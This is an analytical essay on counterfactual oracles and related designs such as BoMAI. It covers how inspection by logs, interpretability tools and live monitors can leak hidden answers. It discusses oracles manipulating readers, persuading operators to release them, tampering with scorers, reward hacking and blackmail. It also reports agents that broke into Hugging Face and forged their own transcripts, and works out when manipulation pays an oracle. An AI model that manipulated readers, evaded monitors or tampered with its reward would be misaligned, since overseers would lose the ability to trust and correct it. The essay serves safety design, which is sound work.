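# AI safety guarantees that depend on an output going unread, and what inspection does to them

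## Oracles, unread answers and the ways of inspecting an AI

In the AI safety literature, an oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. Researchers hope this will make it easier to keep safe than an AI that can send money, write to databases or run machinery. But an oracle can still affect the world through people who act on its answers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) gives an example in which an oracle forecasts a company's profit, and investors and customers read the forecast. Without a forecast, the profit would be 6 (in arbitrary units). Publishing one changes the profit to 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. If the oracle forecasts 6, which would have been correct had nobody read it, the company instead makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

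Now suppose the designers reward the oracle for accuracy. A reward here is a score that the training process computes for each answer, and training adjusts the AI so that it scores higher. A forecast of 6 misses by 1.8. A forecast of x is exactly right when x = 4.2 + 0.6x, which gives x = 10.5. (This calculation is an addition to Armstrong and O'Rourke's example.) If the oracle announces 10.5, the company makes 10.5 and the oracle gets a perfect score. This is a self-fulfilling prediction, which comes true because people read it and act on it.

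In the example only one prediction makes itself true, so an accurate oracle has no choice to make. Real cases are more complicated. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and whose investors also see the answer. Announcing 10% or 90% makes that figure correct, and so does announcing 80%, though only precariously. Since all three answers are accurate, an instruction to be accurate doesn't settle which one the oracle should give. By picking one, it decides something about the founder's life that she never asked it to decide.

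The problem is worse if some self-fulfilling answers are easier to get right than others. For example, a trusted forecast of ruin could drive away a company's investors and customers, and a bankrupt company's profits are easy to predict. Rubi and Johannes argue in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that, because life is chaotic, the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everyone is dead or controlled by a hostile AI. That is speculation about a very capable system, but the incentive also exists in less extreme cases and doesn't require malice. If accuracy earns reward and some outcomes are easier to forecast, an oracle scores better by steering its readers towards those outcomes. This is manipulation in the sense of choosing an answer for what it will make people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke worried about a cruder version, in which the oracle writes something that persuades its operators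 to release it from confinement, after which it can set its own reward.

Heitzig traces the puzzle to a debate among economists and social scientists, from 1928 through the 1950s, over whether anyone can publish a correct forecast of social events, given that publication changes them. Publication can also make a forecast wrong. In *Capital Markets and Oracles*, Levmore (2026) asks how likely it is that the predictions of an oracle with real influence on the market would negate themselves. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper introduced the worry to the study of oracle AI, and the now common term "performative prediction" dates from 2020.

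### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is the counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. It works in episodes, each consisting of one question, one answer and any reward for that answer. In a small, randomly chosen share of episodes, called erased episodes, an automated system hides the answer from people, waits for the real profit, and scores the answer against it. In the rest, called read episodes, people see the answer, and the oracle gets no reward and learns nothing. The oracle therefore gains nothing by swaying investors, because it gets no reward when they can see its answer. Its best policy is to forecast what the profit would be if the forecast stayed hidden, which is 6 in the example. Since the oracle can't tell in advance which episodes will be erased, it has to give the same forecast in read episodes.

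Only the oracle's answer has to stay hidden. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restates the scheme in ordinary machine-learning terms and points out that people may look at the question freely, even to work out the correct result for scoring, as long as the oracle's answer has no influence on that result. The scheme also needs the oracle to be myopic, meaning that it cares only about the reward of the current episode. An oracle that cared about later episodes could use the people who read its current answer to increase its later rewards, without giving up any reward in the current episode.

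This makes the answers less useful. People who read the answer of 6 will see a profit of 7.8. Heitzig objects to this kind of question altogether, because someone who asks "what would happen if I never learned your answer?" and then reads the answer has learned about a world they are not in. That objection seems right for startups and stock prices, where readers' reactions strongly affect the outcome. It matters much less for questions such as next month's rainfall, where nobody's reaction changes the result. In both cases, the objection is about how useful the answers are and doesn't affect the safety argument.

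### Three ways of looking

The safety argument assumes that nobody sees the hidden answer in time to act on it. Inspection can undermine that assumption. Inspection here means any reading of an AI's output, reasoning text or internal state by a person or program outside the scoring system. Developers inspect their systems with interpretability tools, logs and live monitors.

A language model converts the words it receives into long lists of numbers, called activations, and converts those back into words at the end. Interpretability tools work on the activations. The simplest are probes, small classifiers that look for one pattern in the activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious method. One copy of the model turns an activation into a passage of English for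 a researcher to read, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that passage alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the tool's English sometimes includes invented details that were never in the text. It also reports that the tool has to generate hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) for every activation it reads, which takes too much computation for long transcripts. But in one of Anthropic's demonstrations, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, and the tool showed the planned rhyme, "rabbit", before the model had written it. This should worry anyone running a counterfactual oracle, because a tool that can recover a rhyme that way might also recover a profit forecast. A researcher could then learn the sealed answer from the activations without opening it.

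Logs are stored records of what an AI wrote and did, which people read afterwards. They usually include the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. Developers value it because watching the reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than watching only actions and final outputs, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (March 2026) reports that after a coding session ends at OpenAI, another AI model reviews the agent's reasoning and tool use and passes suspicious cases to human reviewers.

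The first reader of a log is often a program, and with large logs it may be nearly the only one. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, running in a cybersecurity test, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board the agents had set up. They spent roughly $400,000 on having AI models read it all. For an ordinary agent, this raises the question of how reliable the AI readers are. For a counterfactual oracle, it also means that "no human has read the answer" is too weak a condition, because a program that has read the answer can pass on a summary, a flag or a score.

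Live monitors read the same kinds of material while the run is still going. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with probes on the activations, followed by an AI reviewer, AI investigators and finally human responders, who can step in before an incident grows. Probes are an interpretability tool, so an interpretability tool can also be a live monitor. A log can be locked away until the company has published its profits, but a live monitor's alarm goes off while the profit is still undecided. If something in the hidden answer set off the alarm, the answer has already affected somebody.

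Any path by which a hidden answer or an internal state affects the scored outcome (the company's profit, in the example) is a leak. Even an ordinary chain of events can be one, as when a monitor flags an odd forecast, an engineer mentions it at lunch, and a colleague sells some shares. A leak matters if the oracle could earn more reward by giving answers that start such a chain.

### Turner's objection

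Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, described a problem with the counterfactual oracle in a 2019 discussion. The scheme protects people from manipulation by giving the answer to a machine instead, so its safety depends on that machine being secure against a very capable AI. The highest-scoring answer to a question about share prices might be one that alters the price-tracking system so that it always agrees, or one that uses that system to escape, rather than the correct price. People can't check whether this is happening in the hidden runs, because the design relies on them not looking.

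The design itself partly addresses this. Wei Dai quotes Paul Christiano, who had proposed much the same scheme under another name, on the value of picking the scored episodes at random: if the AI can't predict which will be picked, there is no noticeable difference between the episodes it learns from and the ones people use. An oracle that had started writing answers meant to corrupt the scoring machine would therefore write them in read episodes too, where people could find them if they recognised them. People still wouldn't see how such an answer affects the machine, because the machine only scores answers in erased episodes.

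Turner raised a related doubt in the comments on Wei Dai's post. The score comes from a physical system that is not causally cut off from the oracle, and even if that system is hard to hack, Turner wrote, "you're still running a system that is looking for ways to hurt you". Wei Dai asked whether the risk wouldn't be much smaller with simple precautions, such as holding the answer in a memory buffer, hardly processing it, and comparing it with an independently recorded result using a simple distance measure. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't push a model towards hacking its grader, and that the question is what aims the model has picked up by the end of training.

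Wei Dai then pointed out that an oracle that aims to match the true result and one that aims to get a good score from the scoring machine behave identically in every episode without tampering. Reading their answers from those episodes can't tell them apart, so Wei Dai suggested that one might have to look at how the models work on the inside. Soon afterwards, Wei Dai noticed that even the first oracle isn't clearly safe, because it could try to match the true result by changing the result. A careful defence of the unread answer may therefore require looking inside the AI, which is one of the ways an answer can get out.

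### What goes wrong when nobody looks

The evidence that developers need to look has grown considerably since 2019. It comes from language models and agents, not oracles, and these have many more ways to misbehave, so it is weak evidence of how often a counterfactual oracle would go wrong. But the fault that Turner had in mind, a system that works on its scorer instead of its task, is now familiar. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies this kind of cheating and that probes can detect it in real time. Similarly, when Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the text that Anthropic's tool produced from its activations described thinking about how to avoid detection.

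Anthropic also ran a more controlled test. Researchers gave a small model a hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, then had automated auditors look for it. Without access to the data that had implanted the motive, auditors with the new tool found it 12% to 15% of the time. Auditors without the tool found it less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools. The tool helped, but auditors using it still failed in more than four out of five attempts on a model built to have a hidden motive, so a clean inspection is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

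Testing before release doesn't remove the need for inspection. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, and that the company paused access to the model. The Hugging Face break-in gives a rough idea of what can happen when nobody looks. Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that its current monitor of reasoning text, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got in.

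Henry's essay also shows why inspecting text alone may not be enough. The agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, and METR found small successful forgeries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning text as they grow more capable. If that is right, inspectors will rely more on activations, and anyone trying to keep an answer unread has the least experience with what can be read from those.

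The guarantees are at an early stage. The counterfactual oracle exists only as a toy experiment on 26 fictional companies. Two formal proposals from 2026 take different approaches. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the consequences of a model's deployed answers entirely out of its training. Heitzig's oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of a single number, and a rule fixed in advance determines the set, so the oracle has no choice over what it reports. The approach closest to daily practice is a rule that some AI laboratories follow with their language models. People and monitors may read the reasoning text, but training must not reward or punish its content.

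## Establish what has to stay unseen

The safety argument for the counterfactual oracle is a few lines of algebra, which also show who must not see the hidden answer and until when. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one message it could send would get it released, after which it would collect the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would send that message. Their other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, addresses this by restricting the oracle to a short list of harmless answers. The counterfactual oracle can write anything, so its designers have to ensure that it gains nothing by sending the message.

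### The derivation

Let F be the quantity that the question asks about, such as a company's profit, and let o be the oracle's answer. Let E stand for the erasure of the episode, and let I_E equal 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where S is a scoring rule, a formula that grades the answer against what happened. In a read episode I_E is 0, and the operators shut the oracle down before anyone reads the answer. In an erased episode the automatic system follows F through a source that the designers chose in advance.

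The scoring rule has to be "proper", meaning the oracle gets its highest average score by reporting the expected value of F (the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). A common choice is minus the squared error, −(F − o)². Suppose a profit is equally likely to be 2 or 10. A forecast of 6 loses 16 points either way. A forecast of 10 loses nothing half the time and 64 points the other half, which is 32 on average, so 6 is the better answer.

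The argument then needs one condition. Writing 𝔼 for expected value, and a vertical bar for "given", it is

𝔼(F | E, o) = 𝔼(F | E)

Once an episode is erased, the oracle's answer doesn't affect the expected profit, on the grounds, according to Armstrong and O'Rourke, that nobody reads o in an erased episode. Since the oracle is rewarded only when E happens and S is proper, its best answer is o = 𝔼(F | E), the forecast for a world where nobody reads the forecast. The escape message no longer benefits the oracle, because it gets a reward of 0 in a read episode, like every other answer, and in an erased episode it reaches only a machine that scores it as a bad forecast.

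Two scoring rules that reward the same forecast while it goes unread can reward very different forecasts once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that another proper rule, 2oF − o², differs from minus the squared error only by F², which the oracle cannot influence while its answer stays hidden. If people read the answer and the profit became 4.2 + 0.6o, as in the earlier example, the squared-error rule would favour a forecast of 10.5. The other rule would give a reward of 8.4o + 0.2o², which keeps rising as the forecast rises, so the oracle would do best by announcing the largest number it could. (This comparison is an addition to their paper.)

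Strictly, the condition should cover more than the average. Under the squared-error rule, an oracle scores better when F varies less. If a hidden answer could make a profit steadier without changing its average, the equation would still hold, but the oracle would gain by giving that answer. The argument therefore requires that o have no effect on F at all in erased episodes. Armstrong and O'Rourke's reason for the equation, that nobody reads o, would also ensure this stronger condition.

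How often the operators erase an episode doesn't change the best answer, because it scales every answer's expected reward by the same factor. But the oracle must not be able to affect the draw that decides whether they erase an episode. Under the squared-error rule, it loses points in almost every erased episode and never in a read one, so if it could affect the draw at all, it would do best by making sure people read its answers.

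In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, people never see an erased answer. The algebra only requires the answer to stay hidden until the system has recorded F and given the reward, because a later reader can't change either of them. This shorter period is safe only if the oracle doesn't care about anything that happens after the episode.

### What the operators can ask

The question must have an answer that a machine can score without help. Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle's answer is informative only if somebody tests the treatment when an erasure occurs. The operators can put several questions in one episode and add up the scores. They can't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle could anticipate the second and would then forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

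The same thing can happen even when everyone follows the rule. A commenter on Wei Dai's post imagined several groups that each run a counterfactual oracle, with separate random draws, to forecast the same market. When one group's answer is erased, the others' answers are still public, so the oracles learn from each other's influence. Wei Dai asked for a specific example, and the profit case can supply one. Suppose oracle A's forecast of 6 is published while oracle B's is erased. The profit becomes 7.8, and B learns to predict 7.8. When B's forecast of 7.8 is published while A's is erased, the profit becomes 4.2 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88, and A learns to predict that. The forecasts climb towards 10.5, the self-fulfilling value, although each oracle trains only on its own erased episodes. To prevent this, the groups would need to share a single random draw.

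### Twenty-six fictional companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. The network's only input is which company to predict. If nobody sees the prediction, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i, so the first company makes 25 and the last makes nothing. If people do see it, the profit follows the 70% and 60% rule from the earlier example. That example was company 20, which makes 6 when nobody sees the prediction.

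The network learns only from erased episodes, and there its squared error falls to zero. Armstrong and O'Rourke plot a second curve for the error in read episodes, which does not fall to zero, because the network is predicting profits in a world where its prediction stays hidden. The size of the remaining error follows from the set-up. A fully trained network predicts the base profit, the real profit in a read episode is 1.3 times that, and so the prediction is too low by 30% of the base. For the first company that is a miss of 7.5. Averaged over the 26 companies, the squared error should settle at about 19.1, which corresponds to a typical miss of 4.4. (These figures are calculated here from the formula for the profits.)

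A network trained on the read episodes would drift towards predicting 1.75 times the base profit, because that is the figure that comes true when people hear it, and its error in those episodes would go to zero. Anyone who compared the two networks by the forecasts they saw would prefer the one that had learned to fulfil its own predictions.

The experiment illustrates what the oracle predicts, but it is a weak test of safety because a network that maps 26 inputs to a number cannot persuade anyone or attack its scorer.

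### Read mode and reward mode

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, reach the same conclusion by drawing what causes what. Their diagrams have nodes for the AI's decision, for its reward and for the relevant parts of the world, with arrows from causes to effects. An AI has an "intervention incentive" on part of the world if controlling that part would let it earn more. For diagrams with a single decision, they prove that such an incentive can exist only if a chain of arrows leads from that part of the world to the reward. (They first delete any arrow that brings the AI information it has no use for.)

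In an ordinary question-answering system, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer. Another runs from the state of the world to the reward, because the grader compares the answer with what happened. The system therefore has an incentive to influence the world and a way of doing it. In the version of the counterfactual oracle that Everitt and colleagues describe, the operators toss a weighted coin after submitting the query:

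- Heads puts the system in read mode. People read the answer, and the reward is 0 whether or not it was right, which removes the arrows into the reward.
- Tails puts it in reward mode. Nobody reads the answer, which removes the arrow from the answer to the world. When the true result is known, a machine compares the two and pays 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

In read mode the system could influence the world but gains nothing by it, so people can study the answer, the reasoning text and the activations as closely as they like, provided that the reward stays at 0 and no training follows. In reward mode the system has a full incentive to influence the world and is harmless only because the missing arrow leaves it no means to do so. Anyone who looks at the answer in reward mode and can act on what they see restores that arrow.

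A missing arrow in a diagram is also only as reliable as the engineering that enforces it. Everitt and colleagues warn that a diagram may be an approximation, and that an AI may find influences its designers left out. They cite a demonstration that the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game makes the game run arbitrary code, which an AI could in principle use to change its own reward.

### Choosing the scored episodes afterwards

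Paul Christiano calls his version of the scheme counterfactual oversight. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* starts from a common problem in machine learning. Developers usually collect examples, label them with the right answers, train a model on them and deploy it. Over time the world changes and the examples no longer match it as well, and the model may also have learned patterns that held only in those examples. Christiano proposes that developers keep labelling a random share of the cases the deployed model handles, and keep training on those. They decide whether a case will count as training data only after the model has responded to it.

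This helps keep the draw unpredictable, which the scheme depends on. Everitt and colleagues' coin toss can do the same, as long as the result doesn't reach the system before it answers. It is safer to toss the coin after the answer is fixed, because then there is no earlier result that could reach the system. Christiano thinks the full procedure is overkill for most purposes, and would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator for it. That seems right for present-day training problems, but a secure generator is an easy precaution with an oracle that might be looking for patterns in the draw.

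In Wei Dai's machine-learning version, the oracle also never stops learning, so that it can eventually adjust when conditions change. Wei Dai warns that an oracle built with current methods might perform very badly while it is still adjusting, "possibly in a malign way". Rare erasures make that period longer. If the operators erase one episode in a hundred, they need 50,000 questions to get 500 scored answers, and people read the other 49,500, including early answers from an oracle that has learned almost nothing. Most of those early answers would simply be wrong. An untrained network is very unlikely to produce a persuasive escape message by chance, and the training doesn't push it towards one. Still, it makes sense to train the oracle first on past questions with known results, which its answers can't change, and then use erased episodes to keep it up to date.

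Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula gives the oracle a reward of 0 in episodes where its output is read, whereas their experiment leaves those episodes out of training. The two approaches are equivalent for a planner that already understands the rules, but they can differ for a network that learns from a record of its past rewards. Under the squared-error rule, 0 is a perfect score, so a long run of read episodes would record a perfect score for whatever the oracle said. With Everitt and colleagues' rewards of 1 and −1, a zero falls halfway between right and wrong, but if erasures are rare, the zeros still far outnumber the informative scores. Leaving read episodes out avoids both problems.

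Statisticians have developed a method closely related to erasure for medical risk scores. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of the ASPRE score, which estimates the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, so that doctors can give aspirin to the patients most at risk. The aspirin makes patients with high scores less likely to fall ill, so a new score fitted to their records would underestimate the danger. The paper proposes a holdout set of randomly chosen patients whom doctors treat without a score. The next version of the score is fitted only to those patients' records.

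These patients go without a useful score, but too small a holdout set makes the next score inaccurate for everyone. Under some simplifying assumptions, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the total harm grows no faster than the two-thirds power of the population. A population a thousand times larger therefore suffers roughly a hundred times the harm, so the harm per patient falls. They also point out that patients who got a score but no treatment are no substitute for a holdout set. Likewise, an oracle's operators can't get by with fewer erasures by training on episodes in which people read the answer and seem to have ignored it. The hospital's problem is easier in one respect, because nobody calculates a score for held-out patients when they come in, so there is nothing to leak, whereas the oracle's hidden answer exists from the start of the episode.

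Random erasure takes more effort than asking an AI what would happen if its answer had no effect, but it occasionally makes that situation real and so produces data about it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes asking such hypothetical questions of "Scientist AI", a planned system that would make predictions without having goals. It also warns that if the imagined situation contradicts the AI's training data, any probability could appear valid.

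### A sealed room

In some designs a person can read the answer and even score it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes one called Boxed Myopic AI, or BoMAI, in which the computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator and has no connection to the outside. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Pressing the button for the room's only door ends the episode before the door opens, with a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The next episode can't begin until an operator has come in and the door has locked again.

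BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise the reward for the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the rewards for that episode are final, so taking over the world would be useless to it. Like the counterfactual oracle, BoMAI is safe because nothing its answer does in the outside world can change its reward. The counterfactual oracle's setup keeps the answer from everyone who could affect F, while BoMAI's keeps it inside the room until the reward is final. The operator can therefore read the screen, a log or the activations inside the room, but a cable carrying any of these to a colleague outside would let BoMAI affect the outside world without ending the episode.

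Cohen and colleagues don't regard the room as sufficient. The rewards are final, but they are stored in computer memory, which can be altered. BoMAI has to learn how its world works, and two theories would fit everything it has seen: that its reward is the number the operator gives, or the number the computer has stored. The two always agree as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. An agent that settled on the second theory might try to trick the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that ends up changing the memory. A later paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), repeats the lesson they drew from this, that a causal diagram with good properties doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

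Cohen and colleagues solve this by making BoMAI prefer theories that need little memory during an episode. A theory that uses ℓ cells of memory gets a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1, so a smaller β penalises memory more heavily. A theory in which the reward depends on outside events has to track the outside world during the episode, so it should need more memory than one that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens. They prove that the probability that BoMAI eventually settles on harmless theories and never returns to harmful ones approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

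The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate harmful theory uses more memory than the true one, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. Cohen and colleagues offer some evidence for the memory assumption from game-playing and control tasks. Among agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard, memory use increased with the size of the environment. This makes the assumption more plausible but falls well short of testing it. The theorem also applies only in the long run. For the period before that, they argue informally that the agent would learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. No one can build BoMAI as described, because it would have to consider an enormous range of theories about the whole world.

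A human operator can score things that no machine can, such as a research proposal. But BoMAI then earns reward for being convincing, and it is correct only to the extent that the operator can tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues consider this a fault that developers could fix by trial and error, for example by asking in the next episode for the best argument against the proposal. They take blackmail more seriously, since BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. They reply that it could only act through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. That works against an open threat, but it would not help an operator who carried out BoMAI's plan without knowing it. However, an agent that really cares only about the current episode would have no reason to make such a plan.

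### The aims of the trained model

The arguments so far describe an AI that maximises exactly the reward its designers specified. A trained model has scored well up to now, but its aims could be different. Wei Dai's post originally claimed that tampering and self-fulfilling predictions can't happen if a secure, simple scorer is the only thing that sees the answer in a training episode. Wei Dai changed position after the exchange with Turner and Christiano, and added a note to the post saying so. The designers need an oracle that tries to match the result while acting as if it had no influence on it, even where it does. Wei Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and wasn't sure that training could produce one.

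BoMAI's problem with stored rewards has the same structure, because a safe and an unsafe model behave identically until the first tampering. Cohen and colleagues could write a preference for the safe model into BoMAI's starting assumptions, but developers who train neural networks have no comparable control over which model they get.

Myopia raises a similar difficulty. Ofer, a commenter on the post, imagined a training method that scrambles the model completely whenever it fails in an episode and leaves it alone when it succeeds. Any model that survives this for long acts to secure success in future episodes, even though the method checks only the current one. Ofer later withdrew the argument as it applied to common training methods, but maintained that it may apply to evolutionary ones. Christiano replied that most algorithms in use are known to converge, at least roughly, on maximising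 the reward of each episode separately.

Wei Dai argued that gradient descent should also remove any tendency to sacrifice the current episode for later ones, since each update depends only on the current episode. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, was less confident. He thought that if an agent's actions in one episode can affect later ones, the agent would naturally generalise to caring about those later episodes too, even if its designers meant it to care only about the current one.

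Wei Dai's argument seems sound, but it covers only manipulation that reduces accuracy. A single number leaves little room for other kinds, whereas a page of explanation can be worded in many ways that convey the same forecast and score equally well while affecting readers differently. Training on accuracy wouldn't push the model away from any of these wordings.

Hubinger also mentioned population-based training, in which developers train many models side by side and keep the most successful. If they measure success over many episodes, they select directly for models that optimize across episodes. A company that tried several versions of its oracle and kept the one that did best over the year would be doing the same thing by hand.

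### A checklist of assumptions

The counterfactual oracle needs all five conditions below. BoMAI needs three of them (the scorer, the myopia and the absence of leaks) and uses the locked door in place of the other two.

- **Unpredictable selection.** The oracle can't tell whether people will read its current answer, and can't influence the choice. The operators can arrange this by making the draw after the answer is fixed, with a random source that the oracle can't reach.
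- **A secure scorer.** The scorer stores the answer, compares it with a recorded result and does nothing else with it. The source of that result has to be secure as well. Wei Dai points out that an oracle might predict that a hostile government or another AI will gain control of its reward signal, and then give answers that serve them.
- **Independently produced labels.** Whoever establishes the true result may look at the question but knows nothing about the oracle's answer.
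- **Myopia.** The oracle cares only about the current episode. Developers can make this more likely by using training methods that score each episode separately, and by not choosing between versions of the oracle on their long-run results. Neither step proves that the finished model is myopic.
- **No leak.** Until the reward is final, nothing that depends on the hidden answer reaches a person or machine that could affect F. That rules out passing on the answer, and also the reasoning text, the activations, a summary of any of these, or the bare fact that an alarm went off.

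## Trace and measure how an inspection reaches the outcome

Of those five conditions, the ban on leaks is the one an inspection is most likely to break. An inspection is a leak if a causal path runs from the hidden answer, through whoever or whatever looks at it, to the scored outcome F before the reward is final. The operators have to check each inspection for such a path.

### The causal-path test

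Such a path exists only if three conditions hold. What the inspector sees must depend on the hidden answer. The inspector must be able to act on what they see, or pass something on to someone who can act. That action must be able to change F, or the recorded value of F, in time. If any one of these conditions fails, there is no path. The table applies this test to some common cases.

| What happens | Does it depend on the hidden answer? | Can it change F before scoring? | Result |
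|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher reads the question | No | Perhaps, but equally whatever the oracle answers | Safe |
| Investors notice that a forecast is missing | No | Perhaps, but equally whatever the oracle answers | Safe |
| People read an answer after shutdown in a read episode | No answer is hidden | Yes | Safe, because the reward is 0 regardless |
| An analyst sees a hidden forecast and trades on it | Yes | Yes | Leak |
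| An auditor opens a hidden answer once the reward is final | Yes | No | Safe if the oracle is myopic |
| Operators ask the question again after an erasure | Yes, through the network that gives both answers | Yes | Leak |
| People read a rival oracle's forecast of the same outcome | Not within the episode | Yes | Safe for one episode, unsafe over many |

In the last two cases, nobody sees the hidden answer. When operators repeat a question, the same trained network produces both answers, so the operators learn from the second what the first contained. With a rival oracle, the path is longer and runs through the profits that each oracle trains on, as in the earlier example of two oracles with separate draws. An operator who only checks who has opened the sealed file will miss both paths, so tracing has to start at the network rather than the file.

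### A leak in the company example

Suppose a forecast in an erased episode reaches investors anyway with probability q. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's 26-company experiment, a company with base profit b would then make b with probability 1 − q. With probability q it would make 0.7b plus 0.6 times the forecast x. If the operators keep retraining the network on whatever profits result, each new forecast is the average profit that the previous one produced:

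new x = (1 − q)b + q(0.7b + 0.6x)

The forecast stops moving when the new value equals the old one, at

x = b(1 − 0.3q) / (1 − 0.6q)

(This calculation, and the others below that use the company formula, are additions to Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper.)

In the old debate over published forecasts, three scholars argued that there should be a forecast that remains accurate after people react to it. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), their argument requires only that the outcome responds to forecasts without sudden jumps.

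Retraining doesn't always reach such a point. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on predictions that affect what they predict, restates a 2020 theorem that gives a sufficient condition. For a well-behaved scoring rule, repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if the outcome is not too sensitive to the prediction. Under squared error the sensitivity has to be below 1. In the company example it is 0.6q, so the forecast always settles. At q = 0.1, each round of retraining removes 94% of the remaining gap between the forecast and the stable point.

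Stronger reactions could prevent retraining from settling. If a published forecast moved the profit by 1.2 times the forecast's size, the sensitivity would be 1.2q. Retraining would still settle when q = 0.5, but the forecasts would diverge when q = 0.9.

An oracle that understood its own influence would do something else. Instead of chasing the last result, it would pick the forecast with the lowest expected error, knowing that the forecast itself might move the profit. That error is

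(1 − q)(b − x)² + q(0.7b − 0.4x)²

which is smallest at x = b(1 − 0.72q) / (1 − 0.84q). For a company with a base profit of 6, the two kinds of oracle end up here:

| Leak probability q | Forecast after repeated retraining | Forecast with the lowest expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.1 | 6.19 | 6.08 |
| 0.5 | 7.29 | 6.62 |
| 1 | 10.50 | 10.50 |

The oracle that plans ahead distorts its forecast less than the one that only learns from contaminated results. A lower forecast keeps the profit after a leak close to the profit without one, which helps because the oracle has to forecast without information about whether a leak will occur. Kehrenberg and colleagues call the retrained oracle's forecast "stable" and the planning oracle's forecast "optimal", and stress that in general neither property implies the other.

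A 10% leak therefore shifts the forecast by about 3% at most, and few operators would mind. They might not even notice, because real profits vary for many other reasons and that variation would hide such a small error. Without it, the leak would be visible in the training record, because the squared error for this company would level off at 0.33 instead of falling to zero.

### When manipulation pays

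In the company example, the oracle can only output a number, and investors respond to every number by the same rule. An oracle that can write text can also give an answer that scores poorly if it stays hidden but very well if somebody reads it, for instance because it persuades the reader to tamper with the scorer.

Let h be the score for an honest answer. A manipulative answer scores M if it leaks and works, and u if it stays hidden. Its expected score is qM + (1 − q)u, so manipulation pays when

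q > (h − u) / (M − u)

With h = 0.7, u = 0.1 and M = 1, the threshold is 0.6 / 0.9, or 0.67. Here the oracle has given up its forecast to make room for the message, and the gamble is worthwhile only if two hidden answers in three leak. But suppose it can attach the message to a nearly honest forecast, so that u = 0.65. The threshold falls to 0.05 / 0.35, or 0.14. If the message fits into the last few digits of a number, or into the wording of an explanation that nobody scores, u might be 0.699. Then a leak in one erased episode out of 300 is enough. (The formula and the scores are illustrations made here, not measurements of any system.)

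A leak of 10% is thus below two of these thresholds and far above the third. The thresholds differ because the oracle has to give up more accuracy in some cases than in others to carry the message, and that depends mostly on the format of the answer. A page of prose has much more room for a message than a single rounded number.

The incentive to manipulate also depends on how hard the question is. If an honest answer scores 0.95 and adding the message lowers the score by 0.05, manipulation raises the expected score only when q is above 0.5, because the score has little room to improve. Manipulation can raise the score more when honest answers score badly. Unfortunately, people are more likely to want an oracle's help with hard questions.

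Rare leaks also affect far more episodes than the ones in which they happen. Suppose the operators erase one episode in a hundred and 14% of erased answers leak, which is about one leak per 700 questions. The oracle can't tell which episodes are erased, so once manipulation raises its average reward, it writes the manipulative answer every time, and people read 99 in 100 of those answers.

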